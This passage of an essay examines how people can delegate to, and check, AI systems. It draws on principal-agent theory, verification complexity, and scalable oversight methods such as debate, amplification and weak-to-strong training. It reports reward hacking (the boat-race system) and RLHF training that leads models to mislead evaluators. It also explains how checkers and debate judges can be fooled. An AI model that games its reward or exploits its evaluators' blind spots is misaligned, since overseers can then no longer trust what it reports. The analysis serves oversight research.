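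A patient who is still unsure can ask another doctor. AI makes this protection much easier to get, since the minister can put her question to three companies' systems in an afternoon. But the systems' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if they learned from much of the same text and picked up the same mistakes.

Each of these protections depends on other people who know the subject, such as examiners, colleagues, expert witnesses or second doctors. The success of laypeople is therefore a good answer to Wentworth as long as human experts can follow the AI's work. They probably can if it proposes a new drug of a familiar type. If the drug works through a mechanism that no biologist has studied, the minister's experts can't judge it much better than she can.

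### Who decides in practice

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how real authority passes to the party with the knowledge. A minister who approves every treatment proposed to her keeps only the formal right to decide.

In their model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out so badly that neither party would pick one at random. The principal finds out what every project would bring with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent finds out with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, it recommends the project it prefers and she accepts, since that is better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Congruence, written *a*, is the probability that both prefer the same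 project, and a project that suits only the agent is worth nothing to her. Her expected payoff is then

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

The first term covers cases in which she knows enough to choose. The second covers cases in which only the agent does, and it happens to choose what she would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole also subtract the principal's cost of becoming informed, which the figures below leave out. In their general version, *a* is the share of *B* she can expect from the agent's preferred project. The probability used here is a special case with two worthwhile projects.

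In this example, the right treatment is worth 100. The minister has a 0.5 chance of being informed, the AI has a 0.6 chance, and congruence is 0.8, so her payoff is 50 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 74. The table compares this with her payoff when the AI improves and when she also stops learning.

| Situation | *E* | *e* | Payoff if *a* = 0.8 | Payoff if *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and AI both partly informed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 74 | 62 |
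| AI fully informed, minister as before | 0.5 | 1 | 90 | 70 |
| AI fully informed, minister uninformed | 0 | 1 | 80 | 40 |

A more capable AI raises her payoff by 16 when congruence is 0.8 and by 8 when it is 0.4. Losing her own knowledge lowers her payoff by 10 when congruence is 0.8 and by 30 when it is 0.4. If both changes happen together, she gains 6 at the higher congruence and loses 22 at the lower. She breaks even when 50 + 30*a* = 100*a*, or *a* ≈ 0.71.

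The changes may well come together, because learning takes time and adds less as the AI improves. In the model, raising *E* by one percentage point adds (1 − *ae*)*B*/100 to the payoff. At a congruence of 0.8, this gain falls from 0.52 when the AI is partly informed to 0.20 when it is fully informed. At 0.4, it falls only from 0.76 to 0.60. A minister who knows the congruence will therefore study less as the AI improves if congruence is high, but keep studying if it is low.

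If she believes congruence is 0.8 when it is really 0.4, she will stop studying, expect 80 and get 40. The best way to correct her estimate would be to look at decisions on which she was well informed and count how often the AI chose what she would have chosen. But if she lets her knowledge lapse, she will have fewer such cases, and so less evidence about whether letting it lapse was safe. Recovering the knowledge may also be slow. A ministry that has closed its toxicology department can't restore that expertise within a month. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI replaces human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make it hard to renegotiate or revoke the arrangement.

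The same model shows how much the minister's formal right to decide is worth to her. If she also gave the AI that right, her payoff in the first row of the table, with congruence at 0.8, would drop from 74 to 68. The right matters only when both parties are informed and they disagree, so it is worth *E* × *e* × (1 − *a*) × *B*, which is 6 here. When *E* is zero, it is worth nothing, even if the law reserves the decision for her.

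Aghion and Tirole find that a boss with human employees can benefit from knowing less. Subordinates who expect her to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss who is too busy to interfere may get better proposals. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organisations always run in a state of overload. A willing AI works just as hard for a minister who will overrule it, so she gains nothing by staying ignorant except the time and trouble of learning that she saves.

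The figures also count an unwanted treatment as worth zero, but it could do harm. If it were worth −100 to her, the payoffs at a congruence of 0.8 would be 68 in the first row and 60 in the last, so the better AI would no longer make up for her ignorance. The break-even point would rise to about 0.86. With congruence below 0.5, an uninformed minister would do best to sign nothing.

Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an ignorant principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence she can verify that rules out the harmful projects. For example, a minister who can't choose between three compounds can insist on toxicity results from a laboratory she trusts. This won't help her find the best compound, but it may keep her from approving a poisonous one.

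*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same theory to AI in management. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even if managers still sign off on the decision. If the AI finds twelve possible treatments and shows the minister two, she can still choose between those two, but the system has already excluded ten that she might have preferred.

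### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

The minister can try to keep control by asking the AI only for facts, but this works less well if its aims differ from hers. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't, has somewhat different preferences, and can say anything without penalty. It shows that such an adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The reports can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

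Suppose a programme needs between 0 and 100 million dollars, with every amount equally likely, and an adviser always wants the minister to spend 10 million more than it needs. If she believed his exact figure, he would add 10 million to the true need, and if she subtracted 10 million to correct for this, he would add 20. She therefore can't trust an exact figure, though she can trust a vaguer report. A formula in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course, implies that the most he can credibly tell her is whether the programme needs less or more than 30 million. If he says "less", she spends 15 million, the middle of that range, and if he says "more", she spends 65 million. When the true need is exactly 30 million, he would like her to spend 40 million, which is equally far from both amounts, so he gains nothing by misreporting. If he wanted only 5 million extra, he could credibly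 distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47 million, but if he wanted 25 million or more extra, he could tell her nothing useful.

She could instead let him decide. He would spend 10 million too much every time, but he would use everything he knows. If she keeps the decision and relies on his vague advice, her typical error (the root mean square) is nearly 18 million. The economist Wouter Dessein established the general result in 2002. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* summarises it as saying that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice whenever the adviser could have told the principal anything informative. In the minister's example, delegation remains better until the adviser's bias reaches about 29 million. Beyond that, she does better to ignore him and spend 50 million.

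There are exceptions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes it safer for the junior to be informative, so for some degrees of disagreement the minister does better by keeping the decision. Rival advisers can also help. Wolitzky describes two advisers who both know the truth and a decision-maker who takes an action they both dislike whenever their reports differ, so neither gains by being the only one to lie. He notes that such an action may not be available in practice. The threat also would not prevent two AI systems from honestly making the same mistake.

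A willing AI has no reason to distort its advice, so it could tell the minister the exact figure, but she may not have grounds to believe it. A system that learned from people's approval might favour figures that people like to hear, even without pursuing any interest of its own. Dessein's argument for handing over the decision also assumes that she knows roughly how large the bias is and that the adviser knows everything relevant that she knows. A minister often knows something the adviser doesn't, such as which hospitals would refuse to take part, and that knowledge goes unused if she hands over the decision without passing it on.

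### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Congruence can be low even when the AI has no interests that conflict with the minister's, because she can't put everything she wants into an instruction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this with incomplete contracts, a problem that lawyers and economists know well. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because people can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't observe. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

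AI designers leave gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat such cases as routine and largely unavoidable rather than as signs of careless design.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" examines why contracts work despite their gaps. In its example, a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human mover on the same terms will walk around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it.

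Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers could fill the gaps by programming in a list of norms, because norms vary so much with the circumstances. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold medical equipment for people with severe injuries. It may still be wrong if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. They think an AI would need to work out, as the mover does, what the people around it would count as part of the agreement.

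AI systems have become much better at this since 2018. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which reflects many unwritten terms, and a current model asked to plan the move would very likely avoid the vase without a special instruction. This must have raised congruence a good deal for everyday requests.

Knowing human customs helps an AI less when a solution is of an unfamiliar kind, because unwritten terms come from precedent. Suppose a minister asks an AI for a cure and doesn't mention consent. The AI finds that the best treatment is a harmless engineered bacterium that spreads from person to person and protects everyone it reaches. Doctors normally need a patient's permission, but governments add fluoride to drinking water without asking each household. Even a system that knows both customs perfectly can't tell from them what the minister would want. Congruence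 between the AI's choice and her wishes may therefore be lowest for solutions that people had not considered, where the AI has the most to offer.

Drawing on contract theory, she can plan to renegotiate, giving a short instruction now and adding to it as the work reveals choices she had not foreseen. Aghion and Tirole describe a related arrangement, in which the agent starts without prior approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. Because of that cost, she intervenes only when she discovers that a great deal is at stake. Both arrangements depend on her learning of these choices and stakes in time, which requires at least some of the understanding that Wentworth wants clients to have.

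She should also be careful about adding targets just because she can measure them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from economics. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Mechanics paid for each completed repair have a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. Similarly, if the minister tells the AI to maximise the number of patients treated in the first year, it may neglect how long the treatment keeps working, which she cares about but won't be able to measure for a decade.

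### How people choose what to delegate

All these models assume that people know roughly how capable and congruent their agent is. Few experiments have tested whether they do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that most research on trust in AI has kept the human as the decision-maker, with the AI assisting on tasks the researchers chose. Such studies can show whether people take good advice, but people who use AI agents also have to decide which tasks to delegate.

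*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI in tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images. The more strongly they believed that the AI would be right, the more likely they were to delegate, and the effect was substantial in every analysis. It was strongest for grammar and weakest for images, where people already delegated so often that belief could make little difference. People with more general trust in automation also delegated more. Neither knowing more about AI nor enjoying hard thinking had a reliable effect.

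Delegating more to a system that one expects to be right is reasonable, but the outcome then depends on whether the expectation is accurate. The result for AI literacy suggests that a general course on AI would not much change what the minister delegates. It does not test Wentworth's advice, because he wants clients to know more about the subject of the task, which is different from knowing about AI. Many participants could also have done the tasks themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who delegate because they have no alternative.

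Research on office work offers some evidence that clients can learn to delegate well. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), workers with more experience of AI stand out mainly because they plan in their opening messages and check the results more thoroughly. Both habits matter more as AI systems take on longer tasks, since users have fewer chances to step in and more depends on the first instruction. However, these are comparisons between workers, and careful people may simply be more likely to become experienced users.

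Choosing the wrong agent can be expensive even in a simple transaction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites experiments in which AI agents negotiated with one another on behalf of consumers, and consumers who used weaker models could end up systematically worse off. A consumer who uses a weaker model doesn't see the price a stronger one would have got for her.

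## Checking an answer one could not have found

The reviewer who answered Wentworth placed most hope in people's ability to judge ideas they could not have invented. A minister who could not have designed a cure may still be able to tell whether it works. Depending on the problem, checking an answer can be vastly easier than finding one or no easier at all.

### Factoring and the class NP

Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but factoring their product, which means recovering the two primes, is very hard when they are large. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difference. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) lists this as the current record and says it took about 30 GPU-years, the work that one graphics processor would do in 30 years. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048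 złamane przez AI* reports that the job took ten days on up to 2,048 processors. The AI system Claude helped adapt the software but did not make the underlying method faster.

Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors, which have 135 digits each. A laptop does this in less than a millionth of a second. Thirty years is almost a billion seconds, so finding the factors took roughly a million billion times as long as checking them. A person with a pencil could check them in a week or two, since the multiplication involves 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits.

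The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. A program by Januszewski and Heinrichs, using an older method, factored a 100-digit number in 29 seconds on one processor. A 155-digit number took about 700 processor-hours, tens of thousands of times as long, yet checking the answer takes only two or three times as many steps. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that when the factors are two 1,000-digit primes, checking them still takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

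Factoring is hard as far as is publicly known. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current encryption, and Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that it is unclear what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces a claim that a laboratory can factor quickly to unconfirmed rumours. If the rumours were true, factors would be easier to find and still as easy to check.

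Computer scientists place problems of this sort in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. One example is whether 200 wedding guests can sit at 20 tables without any two enemies sharing one. The evidence is a seating plan, which anyone can check table by table, although finding it may mean trying an enormous number of plans. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but no one has proved this.

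NP includes only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it gives no reason to expect that answers are easy to check in general. The definition also covers only "yes" answers. If no seating plan works, there may be no short way to show it. The minister will often want this harder kind of assurance. For example, one injured patient is enough to prove that a drug can do harm, but the minister may need to know that it can't, which no single patient's case can establish.

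### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker can do much better if she can ask questions. Suppose an expert says that two wines are different, but the minister can't taste any difference. She tosses a coin out of his sight to choose one of the wines, pours it for him, and asks which it is. She does this 20 times. If the wines were the same, he could only guess, and his chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. So if he is right every time, she can be confident that the wines are different, even though she still can't taste the difference.

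In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, showed how far this idea goes by proving that IP = PSPACE, which means that the two classes contain the same questions. IP contains the questions that a checker with modest computing power and a source of random numbers can settle by interrogating a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A winning strategy must cover every reply by the opponent, so a full written version could be too long for anyone to read.

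The proof works by turning a question into a long sum and checking the sum without adding it up. Suppose a prover claims to know how many settings of 100 switches satisfy some rule. There are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to try. A smaller example has two switches and the rule that at least one must be on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Its values over the four settings add up to 3, which is the number of settings that satisfy the rule.

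A lying prover claims that the count is 4. The checker asks him to add the formula's values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and send her the result in terms of *x*. The true result is *x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 and would expose him. He has to send something false, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3. She then picks a random number for *x*, say 5. His expression gives 11. The original formula becomes 5 − 4*y*, which is 5 when *y* = 0 and 1 when *y* = 1, for a total of 6, so she has caught him. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and these two cross at *x* = 0, so he escapes only if she picks 0. If she picks from a million numbers that include 0, the chance of that is one in a million.

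With 100 switches, she repeats the step 100 times, each time replacing one switch with a random number. A prover who starts with a false total has to keep making new false claims to support it, until only one value is left, which she can calculate herself. This takes her about 100 rounds of simple work instead of 10³⁰ additions. More complicated rules produce curves that can cross several times, so she has to pick from a larger range of numbers.

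The theorem doesn't require the checker to trust the prover, which makes it attractive to people who want to supervise AI, and proposals for debate between AI systems draw on it. But it assumes that the question is exact and that the checker can calculate the last value. "Is this cure acceptable?" is not a formula, so the minister could not put a random number into it. The theorem also assumes that the prover can answer every question in the protocol. An AI that found a good answer by a lucky guess or from long experience might be unable to answer them all.

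### Three kinds of problem

Some answers can be checked without knowing how they were found. The factors of RSA-896 can be checked by multiplying them, and a formal proof can be checked by computer, although people must still make sure that the theorem states what they meant. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean had run it through the checker by the next day. It doesn't matter who supplies such an answer, because the check is the same.

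Other answers need a test that is slow or expensive. Suppose 10% of patients die under the usual treatment for a disease and a new drug would reduce this to 8%. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,200 patients in each group. If the drug would only reduce deaths to 9%, the trial needs about 13,500 in each. These group sizes depend on how much outcomes vary by chance, so they are the same whether a person or a superintelligence designed the drug. An AI could make testing cheaper by finding an early sign that predicts survival, but someone would first have to check that sign against survival data.

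Economic policies are harder to test than drugs because governments rarely assign them at random. When New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with others across the border in Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs. David Neumark and William Wascher later examined payroll records and found a loss. Even though what happened to the restaurants could be observed, economists were still arguing about minimum wages decades later.

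For some questions, people don't agree on how to test an answer. An AI might propose a moral theory about how to weigh the number of people who will ever live against how well they live. Philosophers could check it for contradictions and apply it to cases, such as an offer of ten billion splendid years for humanity on the condition that it never leaves the solar system. If the theory implied that humanity should refuse an offer most people would accept, some philosophers would take that as evidence against the theory, while others would take it as evidence that most people are mistaken. People would also disagree about what counts as success for a plan covering the next thousand years, and nobody who approves it will live to see the outcome.

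Few of the world's most important problems have answers that can be verified just by examining them. Answers to problems of disease, energy and poverty mostly need slow tests. Preventing war, governing powerful AI and deciding what people owe to future generations all have large parts with no agreed test. A single problem can have parts of all three kinds. In climate policy, a computer can check at once whether a schedule for power stations keeps every line on the grid within its limits, while engineers need years to learn how long a new solar panel lasts. How much to spend now for people living a century from now depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. At 1.4%, roughly the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, preventing $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today. At 4%, it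 is worth about $20 billion. No experiment can show which rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much weight unborn people deserve.

AI will probably improve fastest on problems with quick tests, because developers can train a system by trial and reward on any task that a program can score. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the gap between solving and verifying has become one of the most important ideas in AI now that this kind of training works. The minister's AI may therefore be superb at mathematics but only moderately good at the decisions she most wants help with.

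### How much a pass is worth

When an answer doesn't come with a proof, the person who asked for it has to rely on a checker who makes mistakes. Suppose 30% of an AI's answers are right, and the checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 285 of the 300 right ones pass, and so do 70 of the 700 wrong ones. An answer that passes is therefore right about 80% of the time (285 out of 355).

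If *b* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the pass rate for right answers and *f* the pass rate for wrong ones, the share of passed answers that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| Situation | Right answers per 1,000 | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker and AI | 300 | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| 60% of wrong answers pass | 300 | 285 | 420 | 40% |
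| 60% of wrong answers pass, better AI | 720 | 684 | 168 | 80% |
| Original checker, harder problems | 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |

In the second row, the AI has been trained against the checker, so 60% of its wrong answers now pass. The checker still approves nearly every right answer, but most of the answers it approves are now wrong. For 80% of approved answers to be right again, the AI would have to get 72% of its answers right instead of 30%.

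The last row has nothing to do with training. If only 2% of the AI's answers are right, the original checker approves more wrong answers than right ones, so its approval means little. People will want to give an advanced AI the problems that nobody else could solve, and its share of right answers may well be low on those problems.

If a second checker had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 97% of the answers in the first row that passed both checks would be right. The figure would stay at 80% if both checkers missed the same flaws.

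### How training for approval misleads people

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they preferred, including wrong answers that convinced them.

Training an AI to give answers that evaluators pass can raise the pass rate for wrong answers, even if the AI has no intention of deceiving anyone. Suppose the AI can't solve 700 of the 1,000 questions and answers them all wrong. A tenth of these wrong answers are polished, with confident wording and precise details, and evaluators pass 64% of them. The rest are plain, and evaluators pass 4%. Overall, 10% pass. Now suppose each round of training makes each style more common in proportion to how often it passes. After one round, 64% of the wrong answers are polished and 42% pass. After two rounds,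 97% are polished and 62% pass, even though the AI knows no more about the subject and the evaluators are just as careful.

Training for approval also favours right answers over wrong ones when the AI can produce both. It may well improve accuracy on questions the AI can answer, while making its answers to harder questions more misleading. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a related problem in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. Poor mathematicians used to write poorly too and emphasise the wrong things, which warned their readers. AI proofs, he says, look convincing whether or not they are correct, so readers no longer get that warning.

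*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides direct evidence of the effect. Researchers had people judge whether a model's answers were correct, both before and after training it with RLHF. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. On a question-answering task, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. When the researchers used a more general reward instead of one built for the task, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People accepted many more wrong answers, and on the question-answering task they more often did so with complete confidence. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct, its answers did become more correct, which suggests the problem was rewarding approval rather than a faulty training program.

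Models have improved greatly since 2024. Stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot, so it is unclear whether the same experiment would now give better or worse results. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) tested whether such training carries over to real people. It trained a model to write product descriptions using feedback from a simulated audience, then asked real people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The lead is modest and measures appeal rather than belief in false claims, but it means that a company could make its model more persuasive to people without collecting feedback from any of them during training.

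### When a flaw is harder to find

There is a strong case that checking an answer is easier than finding one, even where nobody can write a formal proof. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike accepts that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but says that if a second AI points to a possible bug, he can judge whether it is real much more easily than he could have found it. Clients can also avoid borderline cases by asking for more than they need. A buyer who wants a battery that lasts ten hours but can't measure precisely can insist on one that lasts twelve.

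The website also shows the limits of this case. Users can see that their photographs load, but not whether a stranger could read their passwords. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption program that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The code had been public for about two years, and the error was a missing check on the length of a message. Any competent programmer could understand it once somebody pointed it out, as Leike would expect. But users needed to know that the program had no such flaw, and that would have required somebody to look in the right place.

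A long argument has the same weakness. Suppose one of its 200 steps is wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 50, chosen at random. Even if she never misjudges a step, she will miss the error 75% of the time. The writer may not have noticed it either. Andrew Wiles worked for seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem before presenting it in 1993. According to Live Science, a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. The case supports both sides, since the reviewer found a flaw in a proof he had not invented, but the experts in the audience had heard the lectures without objecting.

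Checking an answer is sometimes provably harder than finding one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A client can avoid this problem by accepting only programs of a simple form, such as ones that repeat each step a fixed number of times. This works as long as good solutions exist in a form she can check.

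Checking works less well when something is searching for answers that pass. A dishonest contractor might do this deliberately, but training an AI for approval has the same effect without any intent, so assuming a willing AI doesn't remove the problem. Training won't remove flaws the evaluators overlook, such as a security hole or a side effect that appears after ten years, and it will favour a flaw that makes the answer look better in other respects.

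The minister could make her check much stricter by refusing every treatment whose evidence she can't follow. Suppose this check passes 40% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Of the original 1,000 answers, 120 right ones and 7 wrong ones would pass, so about 94% of the treatments she approved would work. But she would also turn down 180 treatments that work, which might include the best ones if their evidence was the hardest to follow.

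## Using AI to help people check AI

The minister could safely approve more treatments if another AI system helped her with evidence she can't follow. Scalable oversight methods aim to give her that help, and the simplest is to let her chat with an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with people answering difficult questions. With the assistant, participants did much better than they did unaided. They also did better than the assistant alone, so they must have caught some of its errors.

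AI help is less reliable when the assistant argues for one answer, which researchers call consultancy. In most of their tests, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with a consultant than when they heard both sides. It points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a similar position to a judge with a consultant. A willing AI would not hide evidence on purpose, but training for approval can favour answers that hide it.

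### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a person. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems on the verdicts. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes.

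OpenAI illustrated the idea with a question about the best place for a holiday. One AI system recommends Alaska. The other recommends Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The traveller can check that claim without comparing every destination in the world.

A debate can narrow a large dispute to a single point on which the two sides disagree, so the judge only has to settle that point. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play on both sides, debate could answer any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge working alone could check answers only to questions in NP. But perfect play might require more computation than any machine could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents rules under which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected score even when it can do only a feasible amount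 of computation. Such guarantees apply to precisely stated questions, and if a person does the checking, they also depend on how often that person makes mistakes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete debate about a mathematics problem. Given that *y* is three quarters of *x*, and that *x* to the power *y* equals *y* to the power *x*, the task is to write *x* + *y* as a fraction in lowest terms and then add its numerator and denominator.

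One system, the proposer, works out that *x* is 256/81 and *y* is 64/27. They add up to 448/81, so its answer is 448 + 81 = 529. The other system, the critic, is rewarded for convincing the judge, a weaker AI model, that the proposer is wrong. It tells the judge to look carefully at a calculus step but doesn't identify an error in it. The proposer replies that the calculation is standard and restates what it shows. The judge finds that the critic has offered no valid challenge and decides for the proposer. The answer is right, since *x* to the power *y* and *y* to the power *x* both equal 4/3 to the power 256/27.

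The judge did not have to solve the problem to see that the critic had named no error. This check worked because the critic was bluffing, but a critic with a real objection can also appear to have found no error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is publicly known to have found. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. As far as anyone publicly knows, finding it requires factoring the number, which neither the proposer nor the critic can do. The critic can only guess which claim is false, and the judge will almost always find nothing wrong with the range it picks.

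In this case the critic could use one of the quick tests that show a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. There may be no such test for a long argument about whether a drug is safe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the general problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in which a debater divides a question into parts so that the answer to only one part is wrong and neither side can feasibly determine which.

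Its remedy is to ask the critic, now called the estimator, for the probability that each claim is true. In the example, the estimator can give every range a probability of 99.9%. Together, these estimates imply about one false claim in the whole set, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime. To win, the proposer would have to pick an estimate that is badly wrong. But it can't locate the divisor either, and nearly every estimate it could pick is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. If it splits that range into another 1,000 parts, the error on each part shrinks to about one in a million.

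The drawback of this remedy is that an honest proposer whose argument has 1,000 true steps may get the same 99.9% estimates as the dishonest proposer, because the estimator can't distinguish their arguments. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. A case for a drug that rests on several separate trials is more likely to qualify than one that depends on every step in a long chain of reasoning.

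### Dividing a task into parts

People can also build the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones, so they don't have to judge it as a whole. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes divided the holiday question into smaller ones, such as which climates the traveller likes and how much the flights cost. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on this approach, called iterated amplification.

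In the version that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, a person answers questions with the help of a model. Developers then train the model to imitate these joint answers. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If each question splits into five smaller questions, one answer after three rounds represents 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 smaller answers.

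Small errors can therefore add up. If all 155 smaller answers have to be right, and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the final answer has only about a 4% chance. At 99.9% each, it has about an 86% chance. The person can improve on this by noticing when answers conflict. Debate needs far fewer small answers because it follows only the disputed branch, which in this example means three questions instead of 155. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that both methods end with something a person can manage.

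Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic tasks and found that it learned complex behaviour efficiently. Questions about medicine are harder to divide, because somebody has to think of every part that matters. The minister's advisers might ask about the dose, effects on the liver and interactions with other drugs. If the treatment is a bacterium that spreads from person to person, they also need to ask about consent, and they could miss that question even if they got correct answers to all the others.

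Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead builds up people's ability to judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that models trained to predict human preferences provide feedback to other models, and the process repeats with more capable ones. For the minister, people might first rate summaries of toxicity studies, and developers would train a system to write summaries that people rate highly. People could use those summaries to rate designs for clinical trials, and with AI help on both summaries and trial designs, they could rate whole treatments. But an early fault can affect every later step. If the raters don't notice that the summaries leave out rare side effects, they could later approve dangerous treatments based on those summaries.

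### Learning from a weak supervisor

All these methods try to improve the judge. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead asked how much a strong model can learn from a weak one. They had a weak model label examples, many of them incorrectly, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They then compared the stronger model's answers with the correct ones, which they had kept out of its training.

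Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model closed. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it had learned from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has closed half the gap. They used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, to train GPT-4, and added a method that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way often came close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor.

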